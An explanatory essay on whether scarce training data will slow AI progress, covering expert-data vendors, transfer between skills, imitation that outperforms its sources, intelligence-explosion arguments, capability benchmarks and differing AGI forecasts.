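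In November, Mercor raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Foody (2026), who runs the company, says in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that it now also sells data and testing to ordinary businesses. According to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, Mercor plans to open an office in Asia and wants Chinese developers as customers. Dagens PS reports that its competitor Surge AI has passed $1 billion in revenue.

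This money buys very little text. At Mercor's advertised average of $111 an hour, $4 million a day pays for about 36,000 hours of work, or 13 million hours a year. If the experts typed 40 words a minute without pausing, they would produce about 41 billion tokens a year, or 0.3% of Llama 3's training set. Developers are paying for skills that are missing from web text, and this work does almost nothing to relieve an overall shortage of text.

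### Does every skill need its own experts?

Patel thinks the market for expert training data is evidence of a weakness in how models learn. He points to job advertisements for people who can turn old documents into polished Word files or write market research templates. Each skill, he says, takes at least hundreds of experts. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he describes a supply chain of companies building environments that teach models to use a web browser or Excel. He argues that this preparation would be pointless if models could soon learn on the job as people do.

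The advertisements show what AI companies buy, but not whether models need it. A company might pay for a thousand examples of polished Word files because they make a good model slightly better. Mercor also benefits if people believe that demand for experts will keep growing.

Training on some tasks also appears to improve performance on others. In 2021, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google trained a 137-billion-parameter model to follow written instructions, using more than 60 existing datasets, and tested it on types of task they had left out of the training. The training greatly improved its performance on these tasks, and it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither model saw examples in the prompt. Claude's exam scores in Hindi are close to its scores in English, which also suggests that a model doesn't need separate Hindi-speaking experts for every school subject.

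However, these were mostly short questions and exercises, whereas a lawyer's work on a takeover takes weeks. Transfer to less similar tasks also seems weaker. For example, DeepSeek's training on problems with checkable answers improved its model's mathematics but did not consistently improve its answers to general requests. The evidence suggests that much of the training for one skill carries over to related skills, but that distant skills need separate training.

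Patel accepts that AI companies can afford to teach skills one at a time, because a model can use each skill in billions of conversations. Suppose a skill takes 500 experts 100 hours each at $111 an hour, or about $5.6 million (the numbers of experts and hours are made up). If people use the skill a billion times, the experts' work costs about half a cent per use. If people use a specialised skill only 100,000 times, the work costs about $56 per use, and hiring a person may be cheaper.

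## Do data limits slow the path to human-level and superhuman ability?

If experts have to teach models distant skills one at a time, AI may take a long time to match skilled people across most intellectual work. The argument that data limits will slow progress has four premises:

1. Models need far more data than people do to learn a new skill.
2. Each further improvement takes disproportionately more data.
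3. People produce new data slowly.
4. The substitutes for human data work poorly when no automatic check can tell good answers from bad ones.

If all four are true, progress should slow on skills without checkable answers.

### Testing the premises

The premises hold for some skills and fail for others.

| Premise | Grammar of major languages | Mathematics | Small languages | Professional work without a checker |
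|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models need far more data than people | Only for rare constructions | Yes | Yes from scratch, much less after training on other languages | Probably, but nobody has measured it well |
| Each improvement costs more | Yes, but models learn most of it early | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| Human data grows slowly | Yes, but there is already plenty | Yes, but models can practise on the same problems many times | Yes | Yes, unless companies record or buy more |
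| Substitutes work poorly | They are hardly needed | No | Yes, for local facts and usage | Largely |

Data limits do not slow progress on the grammar of major languages. English has trillions of words of text, and a model needs at most 100 million to learn most of the grammar, so even a very inefficient learner has enough.

Models need more practice than people to learn mathematics, and further progress takes increasing resources. But if a checker can verify its answers, a model can produce its own training material, so the main limits are computing power and the supply of good problems.

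The argument that data limits slow progress is strongest for small languages, because models can't learn idioms and local facts that nobody has written down. But a shortage of text in Tok Pisin does not delay their progress in medicine or law.

Professional work matters most for when AI reaches human-level ability, because AI can't match people across most intellectual work until it can do professional work. When a lawyer negotiates a takeover, for example, the work lasts weeks, and nobody can rerun it to see whether another approach would have done better. The public record contains the final contract but few of the choices that led to it. All four premises are plausible for this kind of work, but the evidence is also weakest here, because nobody knows how many recorded takeovers a model would need.

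### Slower than possible, or later than forecast?

Even if data limits slow progress, human-level AI may still arrive when forecasters expect it. Suppose a measure of ability has been rising by 15 points a year and has 30 points to go (the numbers are invented). A forecaster who extends the trend expects the measure to reach the target in two years. With unlimited data, it might have risen by 20 points a year and reached the target in a year and a half. The shortage delays the target by six months, but the forecast is still right because the past trend already reflected the shortage.

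The forecast will be wrong if the data shortage gets worse, or if the methods that have compensated for it stop working. If progress slowed to 10 points a year after the first year, reaching the target would take two and a half years. So anyone arguing for a delay relative to forecasts has to show that one of these changes will happen, as well as that data is scarce.

### Can a model outplay the people it copied?

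A model trained to imitate human text can sometimes do better than the people who wrote it, although some people claim this is impossible. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) give an example from chess in *Transcendence*. They trained small transformers to predict the next character in the written records of games from Lichess, a chess website. One model saw only games between players rated up to 1,000, and another saw only games between players rated up to 1,300. Both reached a rating of about 1,500. Under the usual rating formula, a player rated 1,500 is expected to score about 95% of the available points against one rated 1,000.

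The models did this by taking a kind of majority vote. Suppose that 40% of players find the best move in a difficult position, and the rest split evenly between six mistakes. A model that imitates them perfectly gives the best move a probability of 0.4 and each mistake a probability of 0.1. If it chooses at random according to those probabilities, and a game has five such positions, it gets all five right in only about 1% of games. But developers can lower a setting called the temperature, which makes the model favour its most probable choice. At a temperature near zero, it plays the best move in such positions almost every time.

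The researchers proved that, in a simplified setting where every expert is equally likely to supply each example, a model can't beat the best expert without lowering the temperature. In their experiments, a low temperature improved the model's estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per move on average, and by more than five in some positions. It helped mainly by preventing occasional blunders.

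A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most players make. If 60% of players fall into the same trap, a model at low temperature will fall into it every time. A third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not do better than those players. The researchers think this is because stronger players make less varied moves, and they did find less variety in that model's training games. They also caution that even if a model removes human errors, that is not evidence that it can find solutions human experts couldn't.

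In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the same idea with invented facts. They simulated 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts and gave random wrong answers about the rest. A GPT-2 model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of the questions correctly. For a typical question, about 20 experts gave the same right answer while the other 80 disagreed with one another. Real experts often share misconceptions, so their most common answer would be right less often.

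Abreu and colleagues describe two other ways to do better than every individual source:

- **Choosing the right source.** Lawyers write more about law than other people do, so a model's predictions about law mostly reflect people who know the subject.
- **Combining knowledge.** If one person knows who wrote a book and another knows where that author was born, a model that learns both facts may be able to say where the book's author was born, even though neither person could.

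Imitation can therefore produce a model that knows more than any one person and makes fewer careless mistakes. To go beyond the combined knowledge of the people it imitates, a model needs another source of information. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, got this information by playing against itself and using the result of each game to learn which moves had worked. It mastered chess in four hours of training, according to Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. A proof checker provides similar information in mathematics. For a takeover negotiation, the closest equivalent is how the deal turns out, which may take years to become clear.

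### Automating common tasks first

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel accepts that models learn very inefficiently but doubts that this will stop them from automating common office tasks, because developers can easily collect examples of those tasks. He argues that nobody would train a person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, but that training a model this way is worthwhile because it can then work on any number of projects at once.

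He is more doubtful about jobs in which people regularly face new kinds of problems. He includes software engineering among these jobs, and says he would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. His view therefore depends on how much of each job developers can prepare a model for.

Patel says AI companies plan to deal with the remaining jobs by automating AI research first. The automated researchers would then invent a way of learning that needs as little data as people do. He leaves open whether models without that efficiency could invent it.

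In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, puts the chance at over 60% that an AI system will be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. According to Transformer, people who expect fast progress start with AI research because computers can test code automatically and the experts who could correct a model's mistakes already work for the company. Once AI has found an efficient way to learn, it would need only a little human data for other kinds of work.

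### Would data limits stop an intelligence explosion?

Forethought examines this plan in detail. It calls a period in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster, while computing power stays roughly the same, a "software intelligence explosion". The explosion would begin around the time when a company's AI systems alone could make as much research progress as its human researchers alone. Forethought expects data limits to slow this process but not to stop it from accelerating.

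According to the paper, the quantity of data is the least worrying limit. Better software can reach the same ability with less data and computing power, and researchers can reuse the same data across experiments. The paper's forecast is that two other problems will cause delays.

Forethought calls one limit the **human-quality ceiling**. So far, developers have improved their training data by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate good work. Both methods rely on skills people already have. Once AI is better than the best experts, it has nobody left to copy, so models must produce better examples themselves by thinking for longer or by attempting problems whose answers they can check. Forethought thinks this is possible but harder. It also notes that data in many areas is already close to the ceiling, so if progress in those areas hasn't slowed, the effect is probably small.

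The other is the **paradigm tax**. Today's models understand transformers partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about them. When AI invents a new technique, only a few reports will describe it. A model that learns inefficiently can't master a technique from a few reports, so AI could match human researchers on old methods but fall behind them on methods it has just invented. Developers could have models write many varied examples, but that would take time and computing power.

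Forethought argues that progress would still accelerate because data limits affect every step about equally. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and then one month to reach superintelligence, which is far above human level. If data limits make both steps take 50% longer, they take six months and a month and a half. The second step is still four times as fast as the first.

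This conclusion depends on the delay staying roughly proportional. Suppose instead that the two steps would take four months and three months without data limits, and that the limits make the first 50% longer and the second twice as long. Each step then takes six months, and progress no longer accelerates. That could happen if each new technique were further from anything people had written about. Forethought responds that the paradigm tax ends once AI can learn new ideas without a large human literature, but it expects AI to learn as efficiently as people do only late in the explosion.

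A reader of Forethought's newsletter raises a related objection, that researchers in a fast-changing field have to learn to judge which directions are good from only a few examples. If AI can't do this, research may not accelerate at all until AI learns about as efficiently as people do. Forethought expects human researchers to keep doing, at first, the parts of the work where there is little data. It also expects AI's advantages, such as speed and the ability to run many copies, to make up for much of this weakness.

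Forethought would be surprised if data limits made an intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It is less confident about the period before the explosion, which affects current forecasts more. Developers have plenty of code to train on but few records of how good researchers decide what to try. Forethought says that if skills learned through reinforcement learning transfer poorly to new tasks, data limits could significantly delay the automation of AI research, and therefore the start of the explosion.

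### The case for a longer delay

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the strongest case that automating AI research would not quickly lead to AI that is superhuman in most fields. Reed argues that nobody gets good at a task without practice, and that AI companies lack the data to let their models practise most tasks.

Reed argues that more efficient learning, an often proposed solution, would not overcome data limits for many tasks because the relevant data does not exist. Programming is unusual because the web contains the code itself, while for most other jobs it contains descriptions and advice. He compares training on such text to training a chess program on commentary instead of games, since a model can write convincingly about how to win a board game and still play it badly.

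Reed also doubts that simulations could provide the missing practice. A model can't tell whether its simulated company resembles a real one without testing its decisions in the real world. Even in programming, he notes, the people who maintain software projects would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. Simulations also can't contain information that doesn't exist until people act, such as how customers will react to a new product when they don't yet know themselves. He concludes that AI will become superhuman in most fields only through slow and expensive use in the real economy.

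Forethought agrees that AI would need real-world data but expects companies to collect it quickly. If 1,000 people in one occupation recorded their screens and surroundings for four months, they would produce over 300 years of experience, far more than a learner as efficient as a person should need. Forethought expects AI to learn most work in competitive industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion. Some companies would refuse to share their data, but Forethought thinks most would agree if the resulting AI were reserved for their own use, or once a competitor had agreed.

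Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can develop an efficient learning method in a data centre and then use it everywhere. Forethought points out that a trained chess program can't play Go, but the learning method behind AlphaZero produced expert programs for both games. Similarly, researchers designed transformers for text, but the same architecture also works for images and sound. Reed replies that researchers can't tell which learning method is best without testing candidates on varied real problems.

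The precedents support Forethought's view that learning methods transfer to new subjects. But chess and Go have exact rules and clear winners, and transformers needed huge amounts of data in each new field, so these precedents don't show that a method developed on computer tasks would learn a lawyer's job from a few years of recordings. Reed's point about unrecorded work is strong for negotiation, management and warfare. It is weaker for work that people already do mostly on computers, because companies could record it. Reed doesn't estimate how long the delay would be, and he says his claim about missing data is partly a guess.

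Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects a delay because he thinks advanced AI will need an entirely new kind of model trained on physical data, according to Landymore's *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*. If he is right, more text would not turn language models into advanced AI.

### Has progress slowed?

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into a single score. The scale gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that. A later analysis by Epoch AI, which starts with OpenAI's first reasoning models in September 2024, found a rise of 14 points a year. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 167, which works out at about 16 points a year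 since GPT-5. (OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra* notes.)

The index shows no slowdown, but it can't show how much faster progress would have been with more data. Suppose new text adds 8 points one year and reinforcement learning adds 7, and the next year text adds 4 and reinforcement learning adds 11. The index rises by 15 points both years, although the contribution of text has halved. This may be why people can find limits to scaling while scores keep rising. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that, according to a long-running Stanford study of AI, scaling is hitting limits.

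Epoch AI's scores suggest that such a shift took place. Models without reasoning training improved by only 6 points a year. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133.1, and DeepSeek-R1, which the company built on the same pretrained model, scored 139.7 less than a month later. Further training, mostly reinforcement learning, added those 6.6 points without new pretraining. To find out how much more text would have added, a developer would have to train two leading models that differed only in the amount of text, which would be extremely expensive.

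The gains also came mainly in skills with checkable answers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examined four measures of ability and found strong evidence of faster progress in three, all of which rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Progress did not speed up on the remaining measure, in which models get five attempts to write working code without outside tools. However, only about a year of data on that measure came from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a change. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check, as would be expected if the fourth premise is right.

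METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of tasks a model can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the best horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold each year. But METR has too few long tasks to measure the best models reliably. In the spring, it estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also says that the organisation lacks the capacity to measure every new model. Its chart therefore can't show whether the trend continued through the rest of 2026.

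A slowdown would not necessarily be caused by data limits. *METR Time Horizons*, an online post, estimates that time horizons have recently grown about tenfold a year and predicts that this growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of computing power. Ord similarly argues that early gains came quickly because developers started with so little reinforcement learning. This explanation for a slowdown would apply however much data developers had.

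Results from inside AI companies give more reason to expect a delay. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with figures from OpenAI and Google on the length of real tasks that their models complete 80% of the time. Extrapolations from test scores gave task lengths 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If the real task lengths also doubled every 131 days, they would take 22 to 23 months to reach the extrapolated lengths. Naam reports that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the forecasts between June and October, so the delay could be longer.

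This gap is consistent with Reed's view that models do worse on work they haven't practised. However, real tasks also involve difficulties that tests leave out, such as vague instructions and hidden requirements. Better training data might help with some of these, but Naam's comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from a lack of data.

### Why forecasts differ by decades

Forecasts made or updated in 2026 vary widely. Clark's forecast of a 60% chance by the end of 2028 is among the fastest. *METR Time Horizons* gives a median of three years until artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people at most intellectual work. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. According to Reed, its writers expect AI to become far better than the best people at every intellectual task within a year of fully automating programming.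 In an April 2026 update, the group estimated that METR's time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and people with a strong forecasting record, published much later dates in June 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among forecasters.

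These forecasts are partly about different things. Clark's is about AI that could build its own successor, while the institute's definition requires AI to be better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The second kind of AI could follow the first within a few years if Forethought is right about how quickly AI could learn other work. It could take much longer if Reed is right, and then both early and late forecasts could be correct.

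Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the field, told The Guardian that an unforeseen obstacle could halt AI's progress but that it would more likely continue, Landymore reports. Based on recent test results, the Forecasting Research Institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. But most of those tests have checkable answers, and the institute's definition of AGI also covers the many professions whose work has no such answers.
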